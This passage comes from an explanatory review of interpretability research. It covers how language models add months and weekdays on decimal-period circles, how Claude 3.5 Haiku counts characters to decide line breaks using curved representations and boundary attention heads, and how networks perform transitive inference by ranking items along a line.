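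These patches are the strongest evidence against rotation on the month circle. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would be at the same point on a circle of twelve months. But when the researchers patched them into addition problems, the model gave different numbers, so it had not yet reduced the sum to a month at layer 18.

The patches also help to explain the model's mistakes. When the model answered a month question wrongly, 63% of the patches into addition still revealed the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In these cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

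The evidence for weekdays is less clear. Patching into addition gave numbers consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. Feucht and colleagues adjusted their predictions to match, but in a later experiment a different numbering, with Saturday as 0, worked best. They say they don't know how the model numbers the days.

### The neurons that do the addition

To find out how Llama represents the sum, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition and found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions, the sums lay on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the period-10 circle, a sum of 14 lies at 144 degrees, the same position as 4 and 24, whereas on a 12-month circle it would lie at 60 degrees, the same position as 2.

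The researchers also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that write strongly into the directions for the sum. Almost all the neurons used for the calendar tasks are among these 28. The table shows accuracy with the whole MLP active, with only these neurons in it active, and with these neurons switched off. The calendar results cover offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Whole MLP | Only the 28 neurons | Without the 28 neurons |
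|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

Accuracy without the 28 neurons is still well above chance (8.3% for months), so the model must have other ways to get some of the answers. The researchers chose the cut-off for including a neuron by eye. They also suspect they missed some neurons with long periods, because when they kept only the 28, most of the errors were in sums of large numbers.

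Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and its output points along the circle with the same period. Neurons in Llama's MLPs multiply two readings of the activation. For example, one neuron with period 5 multiplies a reading that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five by another that responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The angle-addition formulas require this kind of product. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons combine one reading for the starting hour with one for the offset. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons' outputs for each period add up to an arrow that points roughly to 22 on that period's circle.

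A single one of these neurons would fit Nikankin and colleagues' description of a rule of thumb, but together they produce the angle for the sum, so they are more organised than a collection of unrelated rules. Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons follow the angle-addition formulas exactly.

Steering gave more mixed results. The researchers set the angles on the decimal circles to those of a chosen sum, and on average the answer changed to match that sum. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and even then the method largely failed for "three months after January" while working well for "seven months after January". The decimal circles influence the answer, but at their normal size they don't fully control it. Such a large change may also make the model respond in ways it normally wouldn't.

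### What the month circle is for

These results don't contradict the experiments in which Engels and colleagues changed a model's answer by moving a day or month around its circle. If Llama 3.1 8B reads the month from the circle and then converts it to a number, moving August to May's position would change the sum from 14 to 11 and the answer from February to November. Adding by rotation on the month circle would produce the same change, so the experiments are consistent with both methods.

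Llama uses circles to add, but their periods come from the decimal system rather than the calendar, so the shape of the inputs is not enough to infer the calculation. Llama may use decimal periods because it can already add ordinary numbers and only needs to learn how to convert months to numbers and back. Networks trained only on modular addition have no existing method to reuse.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may use their month circles differently. They also didn't examine how the model turns 14 into February. The answer circle in layers 22 to 25 could be part of that step, or just how the model represents a month it is about to name.

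### What errors in multiplication add

A model's mistakes are indirect evidence of how it adds, because different methods produce different errors. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B in *The Shape of Addition*. They argue that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the amount passed to the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. When this amount is close to a whole number, a small error in the estimate can change the carry and make the digit that receives it wrong by one.

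Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors came from carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often shifted one number by a few places before adding.

Multiplication errors follow a different pattern in some models. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models. For Qwen3.5-2B, an explanation based on rounding carries fitted the errors worse than assuming a constant error rate. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random errors. In the two highest columns of the longest answers, most errors were off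 by one.

A network that represented digits on circles with periods 2 and 5 could make errors like those in the tens column. Knowing whether a digit is odd or even, and its remainder after division by 5, is enough to identify it. If the network gets only the remainder wrong, 4 can become 0, 2, 6 or 8, but never 3 or 5. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that separate neurons in Llama handle different periods. When they switched off the two neurons with period 2, Llama became more likely to give a neighbouring answer that was odd instead of even, or the reverse.

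However, the pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Llama normally writes up to three digits as one token, so a circle with period 2 would encode whether the last of them is odd or even, but nothing about the tens digit. But the pattern was also absent when Bolton and colleagues made Llama write each digit separately. Llama got only 25% of the problems right, so its errors may have been too varied for the pattern to show. Bolton and colleagues looked only at answers, and they propose activation patching to test whether Qwen represents odd and even separately from the digit itself.

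## How does a model use a curved layout to count characters?

An arithmetic prompt contains the numbers the model has to combine, but a model continuing fixed-width text, such as an old email or a scanned court ruling, has to work out the numbers itself. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced, from the tokens to the output, how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line. Nanda and colleagues had traced a calculation this way in a far smaller network.

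### The task

One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters, although the prompt doesn't include the limit. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. That leaves eight, but the next word, "aluminum", needs nine including the space before it. The model should therefore output a newline, the token that ends a line. In a second version, the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin", which fits.

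A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has. To predict a newline, it needs the length of the current line, the width limit and the length of the next word. The researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability at every width.

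### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues define the character count as the number of characters since the last newline, including the current token. They looked for it with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Among its 10 million directions, or features, they found ten that track the character count in the early layers. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active together. The ranges get wider as the count grows, so the features distinguish large counts less precisely, as on a compressed number line.

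The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular area. *Spatial encoding in primate hippocampus during free navigation* reports that, in marmosets on an L-shaped track, the recorded cells' areas covered the whole track. *A Topological Paradigm for Hippocampal Spatial Map Formation Using Persistent Homology* reports that recordings of only 40 to 50 such areas are enough to retrace a rat's path through a small space. In both the brain and the model, a few overlapping ranges can cover a continuous quantity, but this doesn't imply that the two calculate in the same way.

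The features also trace a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve like a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated twist. The ten features alone reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks.

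A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, although the counts, like the years, lie on a curve rather than a straight line. Even with an R² this high, the typical error would be about 5 characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. Probes trained to pick out the exact count also had a typical error of 5.

### Why the curve ripples

If the model stored the count as a distance along a single direction, each step would have to be larger than the noise for the model to tell 42 from 43. The vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, but a transformer rescales activations before each layer, which would remove most of that difference. The model could instead give every count its own perpendicular direction, but this would take 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 142, so a small error in the estimate could matter as much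 as a large one.

A curve that winds through a few dimensions is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar, while its bends keep other counts apart without long vectors. To show the effect on similarity, Gurnee and colleagues started with 150 points around an ideal circle, each similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. They then kept only the five dimensions that best preserved this pattern. As the distance between two points around the circle grew, their similarity now fell below zero and then rose again, instead of staying at zero. They call this effect ringing.

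The five dimensions hold a constant and the two slowest circles, so the ripples are again higher Fourier terms. If each point is similar only to its closest neighbours at first, the similarity at an angle θ becomes roughly (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5:

| Angle between two points | 0° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

Haiku's average vectors, probes and features all show this kind of ringing. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others.

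The researchers call the rippled curve optimal, but that claim applies to the simplified models. They didn't test whether another layout would let Haiku break lines more accurately. Their argument does apply to a case that word statistics can't explain directly, because the character count is not a word in the text.

### Adding up token lengths

Each token's embedding contains information about the token's length. In the first layer (layer 0), five attention heads use these lengths to estimate the number of characters since the previous newline. One head attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, the line is short, so the head's output points towards counts of 5 to 20. Once its attention has left the newline completely, the line has about eight tokens of about five characters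 each, so the head's output points towards 40. The head lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

The other heads do the same for different stretches of the line. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, and the sum of the outputs forms the curve. Several heads are necessary because a single head, unlike an MLP, can't add a bend. Estimates from the five heads had an R² of 0.93. The heads in the second layer refine the first estimate, and estimates from eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left out the MLPs, which affected the count about a quarter as much as the attention heads did.

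### Rotating one curve onto another

Each newline token encodes, on a second curve, the width of the line it ends. Haiku compares the two curves using attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads. An attention head multiplies the current activation by one matrix to get a query and each earlier activation by another to get a key. The larger the dot product of the two, the more the head attends to that earlier position.

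A plain circle shows how this can measure the space left. Let w be the angle for one character, small enough that the counts go round less than once. If the head's matrices put the count i at the angle w(i + ε) and the width k at the angle wk, their dot product is

cos(w(i + ε − k)),

which is highest when i = k − ε. With ε = 8, the head attends most strongly to the newline after 42 characters if the lines are 50 wide, and after 62 if they are 70 wide. The same head therefore works for any width. If counts and widths lay on straight lines through zero, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. It would keep growing with the count and have no peak near the end of the line.

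Haiku's curves are more complicated than a circle, but the measurements fit this description. Before the head applied its matrices, the cosine similarity between the count and width vectors peaked at about 0.25, when the two numbers were equal. Afterward, it peaked at almost 1, at counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. A matrix can slide a rippled curve along itself if the curve consists of Fourier features, but generally not if it comes from the simulation with attracting and repelling points.

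One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output is about the same at 5 as at 17. Haiku has sets of about three such heads, each with a different offset. The first head's output changes most from 0 to 10 and from 15 to 20 characters left, the second's from 10 to 20, and the third's from 5 to 15. The sum of their outputs spaces the character counts evenly along a curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of the sum's variance. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others, which is good evidence for their account.

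### Comparing the space with the next word

About 90% of the way through the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next token lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. Adding the two vectors therefore gives something like a point on a graph, with the characters left (r) on one axis and the length (ℓ) on the other. The word fits if r − ℓ ≥ 0, so a plane can separate the cases that fit from those that don't. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" (ℓ = 9) falls on the side where the line should break, and "tin" (ℓ = 4) falls on the side where the word fits. If both quantities were represented along the same direction, 8 characters left and a length of 4 would give the same point as 4 characters left and a length of 8.

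On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a token that should be followed by a newline above one that shouldn't 91% of the time. The researchers placed the boundary using the true next word, so some of the errors come from cases where Haiku expected a different one. They also think there must be another mechanism for words made of several tokens. Haiku doesn't seem to check every possible next word and move probability to the newline from those that are too long.

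### Tests that change the count

Gurnee and colleagues first zeroed out the directions that represent the character count in one early layer. This made Haiku's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. As a control, they zeroed out the same number of random directions.

They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt. If μ(c) is the average activation for the count c, the new activation is

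a − μ(42) + μ(c).

They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether Haiku broke the line. A similar replacement in the two dimensions for the number of characters left also worked, so both curves influence the decision.

Another test used the string @@. In records of changes to computer code, @@ marks a point where it can make sense to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. When the researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines, these heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. The string also misled Haiku when they asked it directly which of two texts was shorter.

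They repeated the insertion with 180 two-character strings. The newline had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt and usually remained the most likely token. A few strings, including >>, }} and ||, strongly disrupted this prediction. Most of these were related to code or used as separators. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more, as the explanation predicts. The researchers compare this to visual illusions in which a misleading cue changes how long a line looks, but they don't claim that the causes are the same.

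### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models with public weights, using text wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a newline in the right place, and how well a linear probe read the count at the best layer.

| Model | Correct newlines | Probe R² | Best layer | Variance in three components |
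|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

The two Pythia models represent the count about equally well, but the larger one is right far more often. The smaller model may lack a later step, such as the comparison with the width. Pythia-410m did much better than the largest GPT-2, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more. In the stronger models, the curve turned only about once over the 150 characters, so it is hard to tell a helix from another gently bent curve.

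Before using an ideal helix as a training target, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that the curve matters for line breaking in Llama 3.1 8B. Three components captured 96.8% of the variance among the averages. Removing them sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random directions had almost no effect.

Models also compare two curves in other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a set number of words and found three heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the end approaches. The same heads work when the model has to infer the length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be just as long. When the researchers replaced the activations at the tokens that closed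 the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end early.

In these heads, the keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions lie on matching curves with ringing, as in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues also found the heads' countdown signal near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study, but the model and tasks were different.

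### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. One can read the count from either the strengths of the ten features or the position along the curve. Likewise, one can describe what a boundary head does as many separate interactions between features or as a single rotation. They call the extra effort of the feature description a complexity tax, because it breaks a simple operation into many pieces.

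The features were still essential for finding the mechanism. The researchers had made little progress with probes and patching at first. They hadn't separated the character count from the line width, didn't expect the width to be stored only at newlines, and probed for a single direction. They found the right quantities through the features, though these looked like vague "newline" features until the team tested them on text with known line widths.

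Dictionaries of different sizes divided Haiku's character counts into similar ranges, which suggests that the ten features are not arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues found less tidy divisions of other curves in Llama 3.1 8B, where their sparse autoencoders spread each curve over more features than it had dimensions, and many of these features overlapped. For years, some features responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. One such feature gives little idea of the curve, and steering with it can push an activation off the curve.

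The description as a curve is easiest to use when researchers already know which quantity to measure, and Gurnee and colleagues had no general method for finding such curves automatically. They relied on features alone to analyze the choice of the next word. They also didn't establish how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when the width changes within a document.

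## Does putting items in order along a line help a network generalise?

A network that counts characters has probably seen every count many times during training, so a stricter test of a layout is whether it helps a network answer questions it has never seen. Researchers test this with transitive inference, concluding that A ranks below C after learning only that A ranks below B and B below C. They train a network on neighbouring pairs from a hidden order, then ask about pairs further apart. The design comes from psychology, where Bryant and Trabasso used it with young children in 1971. Later experiments found transitive inference in monkeys, rats, pigeons, fish and wasps.

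### One score per item

Suppose the order is A, B, C, D, E, from lowest to highest. The network trains on AB, BC, CD and DE, and the test consists of the six other pairs. One score per item is enough to solve it:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

To compare two items, the network subtracts one score from the other, and the sign gives the answer. B and D never appear together in training, but their scores differ by 1 − (−1) = 2, so D ranks higher. The exact scores don't matter. Any scores that put the four neighbouring pairs in the right order also put B below D, because

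s(D) − s(B) = [s(D) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(B)],

and both terms on the right are positive. BD is the most informative test pair. A is always the lower item in training and E always the higher one, so a network could get the other five pairs right just by memorising that. A single score works only for relations that form one order. Finding a route through a branching set of memorised links, for example, takes more than a position on a line.

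Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, prove that a model is automatically transitive if it represents the two items separately and adds their contributions. Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, apply least-squares estimation to the task and obtain a linear classifier. If the input is +1 for one item and −1 for the other, the classifier's weights are the scores. But a network could also memorise the four training pairs in a lookup table, which would give no answer for the untrained pair B and D. Whether the network generalises depends on which of these solutions training produces.

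The scores also predict the symbolic distance effect, in which animals generally do better on pairs that are further apart. A small random error is more likely to reverse B and C, which are 1 apart, than A and E, which are 4 apart. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* contrasts this with reasoning from one premise to the next, which should make distant pairs harder because they need more steps.

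### Why training can favour a line

Singh argues that networks form a line because of weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. In the argument, the network reads each item's score from its embedding h along a fixed direction w of length 1, so s = w · h. It must separate neighbours by at least a margin γ, and weight decay picks the smallest embeddings that do so:

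minimise Σ‖h(i)‖² subject to s(i+1) − s(i) ≥ γ.

Any part of an embedding at right angles to w adds to the total without changing the item's score, so the best solution has no such part and all the embeddings lie on one line. The sum of the squared scores is smallest when every gap is exactly γ and the scores are centred on zero. For five items and γ = 1, this gives the scores in the table above, with a total of 10.

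Singh tested this on one-layer transformers with chains of 10, 15 and 20 items. With 15 items, there are 28 training examples (14 neighbouring pairs in both orders) and 182 test examples. The network got the training pairs right almost immediately and the distant pairs only later, as in grokking. As its accuracy on distant pairs rose, the embeddings gathered along their first principal component. At the peak, an item's position on that component correlated at 0.96 with its true rank for 15 items. The network's confidence, measured as the right answer's score minus the wrong one's, grew with the distance between the items. Without weight decay, the embeddings never lined up this way.

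After the peak, the line and the accuracy on distant pairs both got worse, although the weight decay stayed the same. Singh acknowledges that the argument can't explain this, because it describes the solution weight decay should prefer, not why training would move away from it. Singh also measured everything when accuracy on the test pairs was highest, so the results look better than they would at a typical point in training. Singh never altered the embeddings, so the experiment shows that the line and the generalisation appear together but not that one causes the other.

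The same measurements on the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B gave weaker results. The digits 0 to 9 correlated best with rank on the second component, at about 0.81, because 0 lay far from the other digits on the first. Adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic" were also roughly in order, though Singh ranks them above the digits in one place and below them in another. The months reached only 0.41. Singh attributes this to the calendar being a cycle, but a correlation this weak is hardly evidence of any order. Twelve random positions would produce one at least as strong about 19% of the time, and a perfect circle could produce anything from 0 to 0.79, depending on the component's direction. The correlations were about the same at every depth, as expected if the model had learned these orders long before the test.

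### Wider gaps at the ends

In Singh's small transformers, the lowest and highest items lie further out than even spacing would put them. Singh says this is because an end item has only one neighbour, so it can drift outwards with a smaller penalty. That doesn't follow from the minimisation problem, whose only solution has equal gaps. The penalty is the square of the score, so moving an end item outwards adds more to the total than moving any other item the same distance. Moving E from 2 to 2.5 raises the total from 10 to 12.25, and no constraint requires it.

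Wider gaps do follow from the loss that Singh's network minimised. With two possible answers, its cross-entropy loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−gap)), which keeps falling as the gap grows instead of stopping at a margin. With weight decay of strength λ, the quantity to minimise is

Σ log(1 + exp(−(s(i+1) − s(i)))) + λ Σ s(i)².

Setting the derivative for each score to zero gives

2λs(i) = g(i−1) − g(i), where g(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(i+1) − s(i))).

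Here g(i) measures how strongly the loss pushes items i and i+1 apart, and it is larger when the gap is smaller. At the ends, the term for the missing neighbour is zero. In the lower half of the order, the scores are negative, so g(i−1) is smaller than g(i), and the gap below each item is wider than the gap above it. The upper half mirrors this, so the gaps narrow from both ends towards the middle.

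With five items and λ = 0.01, the scores are −4.31, −1.95, 0, 1.95 and 4.31. The outer gaps are 2.36 and the inner ones 1.95. Weaker weight decay makes all the gaps larger, but the difference between outer and inner gaps stays at about 0.4. The ratio of outer to inner gaps therefore approaches 1 as λ goes to zero, as in the margin problem, where the gaps are equal.

This derivation treats the rest of the transformer as a fixed direction, so it shows that the loss is enough to widen the gaps at the ends, but it doesn't rule out other causes. People also judge pairs that include an end item faster and more reliably than other pairs, and wider gaps at the ends would produce such an effect.

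### Orders with an exception

Lippl and colleagues also studied models whose representation of a pair partly mixes the two items. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, write the output of such a model for items j and k as

f(j, k) = r(j) − r(k) + t(j, k).

The r terms are scores, and t is a separate term for one specific pair, which is zero for every pair outside the training set. The balance between them depends on the conjunctivity factor

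α = 1 − 2(κₒ − κ_d) / (κₛ − κ_d),

where κₛ, κₒ and κ_d are the similarities between the model's representations of two identical pairs, two pairs that share one item, and two pairs that share none. At α = 0 the model has only scores, and at α = 1 it is a lookup table. Networks with one hidden layer typically have values up to about 0.3. In an ordinary order, every model with α below 1 generalises correctly, because keeping the weights small favours scores.

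These proofs apply to networks that train only their final layer. Lippl and colleagues found that many networks that also learned their internal representations generalised poorly. These networks kept their hidden weights small, which led to a local code without transitivity. Keeping weights small therefore doesn't guarantee a line, because the result also depends on which weights are kept small.

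An exception to the order makes generalisation harder. For example, suppose 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and so on up to 9, but 6 also beats 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, which no set of scores can represent. The model needs pair-specific terms for the loop, but ideally it still infers that 3 beats 7. The table shows the item scores that result from keeping either the scores or the pair-specific terms as small as possible, if the scores of each remaining neighbouring pair must differ by exactly 1.

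| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest pair-specific terms | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Smallest scores | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The scores in the upper row rank 3 above 7, but those in the lower row wrongly reverse this because each half of the order is centred on zero. A trained model's scores fall between the two rows, and are closer to the lower row when α is large. In an earlier version of the theory, Cheng and Lippl (2025) calculated in *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* that a model with seven items, A to G, and one exception between C and E generalises only if α is below 0.3.

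Stronger weight decay can also make the model put 7 above 3. Weight decay can therefore help or harm generalisation, depending on whether the training data fit a single order.

Cheng and Lippl tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models on the results of sports matches and on which poker hand is likelier to win, where real loops of this kind occur. The models generalised well when the data contained no exceptions. With an exception, they still usually got pairs on the same side of the loop right, but their results across the loop were inconsistent, and some models were systematically wrong. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the final layer and strengthened the penalty, accuracy on 3 against 7 fell below chance, while accuracy on 1 against 3 never did. This agrees with the theory, although the theory leaves out a language model's prior knowledge of poker and real teams.

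### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

In the examples so far, the order stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. A prompt can also give a language model a new order. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small two-layer transformers on each kind of problem, using seven images of handwritten characters.

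When the order stayed fixed, the network learned neighbouring pairs and then did better than chance at every distance, with higher accuracy when the items were further apart. At the final layer, the first principal component arranged the pairs by the distance and direction between their items.

In the other condition, every training sequence had a new order. The prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs, and the question repeated one of them. The network learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. It got neighbouring pairs right but showed no transitive inference on distant ones, except where it could use the fact that an end item always wins or always loses. Its activations had no component for distance. When the training questions included distant pairs, the network learned to answer them but showed no symbolic distance effect.

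Geerts and colleagues also trained a network to infer linear functions from examples in its prompt, then gave it the ordering task without further training. This time the network inferred the order of distant pairs, and it did better the further apart the items were. A network can therefore arrange new items along a line from the prompt alone, but learning to compare neighbours doesn't necessarily teach it to do so.

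The researchers also asked seven language models to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle. The number line led to better answers in every model except Gemma 1B, the smallest, mainly when the stated order differed from the real one. The researchers didn't examine the activations, so they can't say whether the instruction changed how the models laid out the items or just made the task clearer.

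### Reading ranks or reasoning step by step

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* that people and networks solve transitive inference in two ways. The geometric strategy is to store a rank for each item and compare the two ranks. The algebraic strategy is to start from one item and follow the premises until reaching the other item or the end of the order.

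If noise with standard deviation σ affects the comparison of ranks, the chance of a right answer for two items d places apart is Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the algebraic strategy, Russin and colleagues assume that the system guesses if its search needs more than K steps. The chance of a right answer is then ½ + ½P(L ≤ K), where L is the number of steps the search needs. The table uses the values from their illustration: nine items with no questions about the two ends, σ = 3, and a limit K of 1 to 5 steps, each equally likely.

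| Distance | Comparing ranks | Following premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 84% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 91% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 77.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 75% |

The exact percentages depend on these assumptions, but the trends are opposite, so researchers can use behaviour to tell the strategies apart. Russin and colleagues predict that a system with both strategies will compare ranks for familiar items and follow premises for new ones. To rank a new order, the system would have to read every premise before answering a single question, whereas following the premises usually takes fewer steps.

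In their first test, the researchers trained ten small transformers to follow premises on 100 orders, then taught them one fixed order of seven items from neighbouring pairs. Accuracy rose with the distance between items in the fixed order but fell with distance in new orders, where distant pairs also needed more written steps. The reversed effect is not surprising, because the researchers had trained the networks to write out this kind of step-by-step search. The ordinary effect is more informative because it appeared without weight decay. Weight decay was necessary in Singh's experiment, but other transformers can learn an order without it. This may be because gradient descent, when it trains a linear readout starting from zero, already finds the solution with the smallest weights.

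The test on people is stronger because, beyond some practice at combining clues, nobody taught them a particular search procedure for the experiment. Forty adults learned which of seven objects some aliens preferred, over 100 questions about neighbouring objects. They then answered questions about these objects with the clues hidden, and about new objects with the clues on screen. Accuracy rose with distance for the learned objects and fell for the new ones. Response times grew steeply with distance for the new objects but did not change significantly for the learned ones.

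Language models showed the same reversal. For familiar items, the questions covered five real orders, such as countries by population, and the prompt gave no premises. For new items, the prompt gave the relative heights of eleven people in ten comparisons, listed in scrambled order. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in familiar orders and fell with distance in new ones, even when the models answered immediately. When the models reasoned in writing first, 18 of 19 wrote more for new orders as the distance grew.

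The rise in accuracy with distance for familiar items is less impressive than the fall for new ones. Russin and colleagues chose the countries and animals so that Qwen3-32B, one of the models, would be near chance on neighbours and almost perfect at distance 6, and distant items also differed more in real size. Neither fact explains the fall, but it may depend on the format, since earlier studies found that language models given the premises in a prompt did better on distant pairs. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model that writes no reasoning steps finds distant pairs harder because its fixed number of layers limits how many premises it can combine, but the cause is still unclear.

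How often each order recurs in training affects whether a network learns to recall familiar orders, handle new ones, or both. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 orders of the same items and varied how often each appeared. When a few orders dominated, the networks became good at recalling them but worse at handling new ones. When all were equally common, the networks handled new orders well but were worse at recalling those from training. Over a wide range in between, they did well at both.

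### Removing the stored order

To test whether networks use the stored ranks, Russin and colleagues found the direction along which activations varied with rank and removed it at every layer. In the small transformers, this greatly reduced accuracy on the familiar order but left accuracy after step-by-step reasoning mostly intact. Disabling two attention heads per network that read the relevant premises made reasoning about new orders much less accurate but didn't change recall of the familiar order. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern when they removed the rank direction for US states by population or disabled 32 of its 4,096 heads.

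The experiment provides the causal evidence that Singh's study lacks. Models use the stored ranks to compare familiar items, and they use mostly separate mechanisms to reason from premises. However, like a successful linear probe, the experiment doesn't show that the items lie on a straight line.

The two strategies may still compete during learning. Networks that learned a fixed order with their premise-reading heads disabled later did better on distant pairs from that order. Russin and colleagues compare this to an earlier experiment with midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory. People who took it before learning an order did better on new pairs afterwards, but each group had only 11 people.

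### When the premises contradict the stored order

A stored order helps when the items are familiar and the correct answer matches the order the network has learned, because the network can then answer a question about any pair with a single comparison. It leads to wrong answers when the premises contradict that order. If the premises are that toasters are larger than trucks and trucks are larger than windmills, then toasters must be larger than windmills. A network that relies on its stored sizes will answer that they are not, and the wide gap between the two sizes will make it more confident in that answer.

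Russin and colleagues reversed a familiar order in the prompt so that it conflicted with the order the model had stored. When their small transformers couldn't reason before answering, they did worse than chance on distant pairs. Removing the direction that encodes rank removed this bias, so the stored order was the cause. Language models were instructed to use only the comparisons given in the prompt. Even so, in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject, their immediate answers were more accurate when those comparisons matched the real order than when they reversed it.

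People were also more accurate when the statements were true. In a second experiment, 99 adults read eight statements about the weights of nine animals and answered questions according to them. Accuracy rose with distance for the group with true statements but fell with distance for the group whose statements followed a shuffled order, which suggests that the second group had to work through the statements.

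Step-by-step reasoning often corrected the models' mistakes. With reversed premises, more reasoning improved accuracy in 98 of the 110 combinations, and distant pairs generally needed more of it. But reasoning can fail when the chain is long. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, compared models that wrote a proof before judging a logical statement with models that answered directly. Writing a proof helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. On one set of problems with very long proofs, the models that answered directly were up to 50 percentage points more accurate, partly because the proof-writing models sometimes didn't finish their proofs. A simpler task with chains of transitive relations showed a similar trade-off.

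## Does a spatial layout help a network store and retrieve facts?

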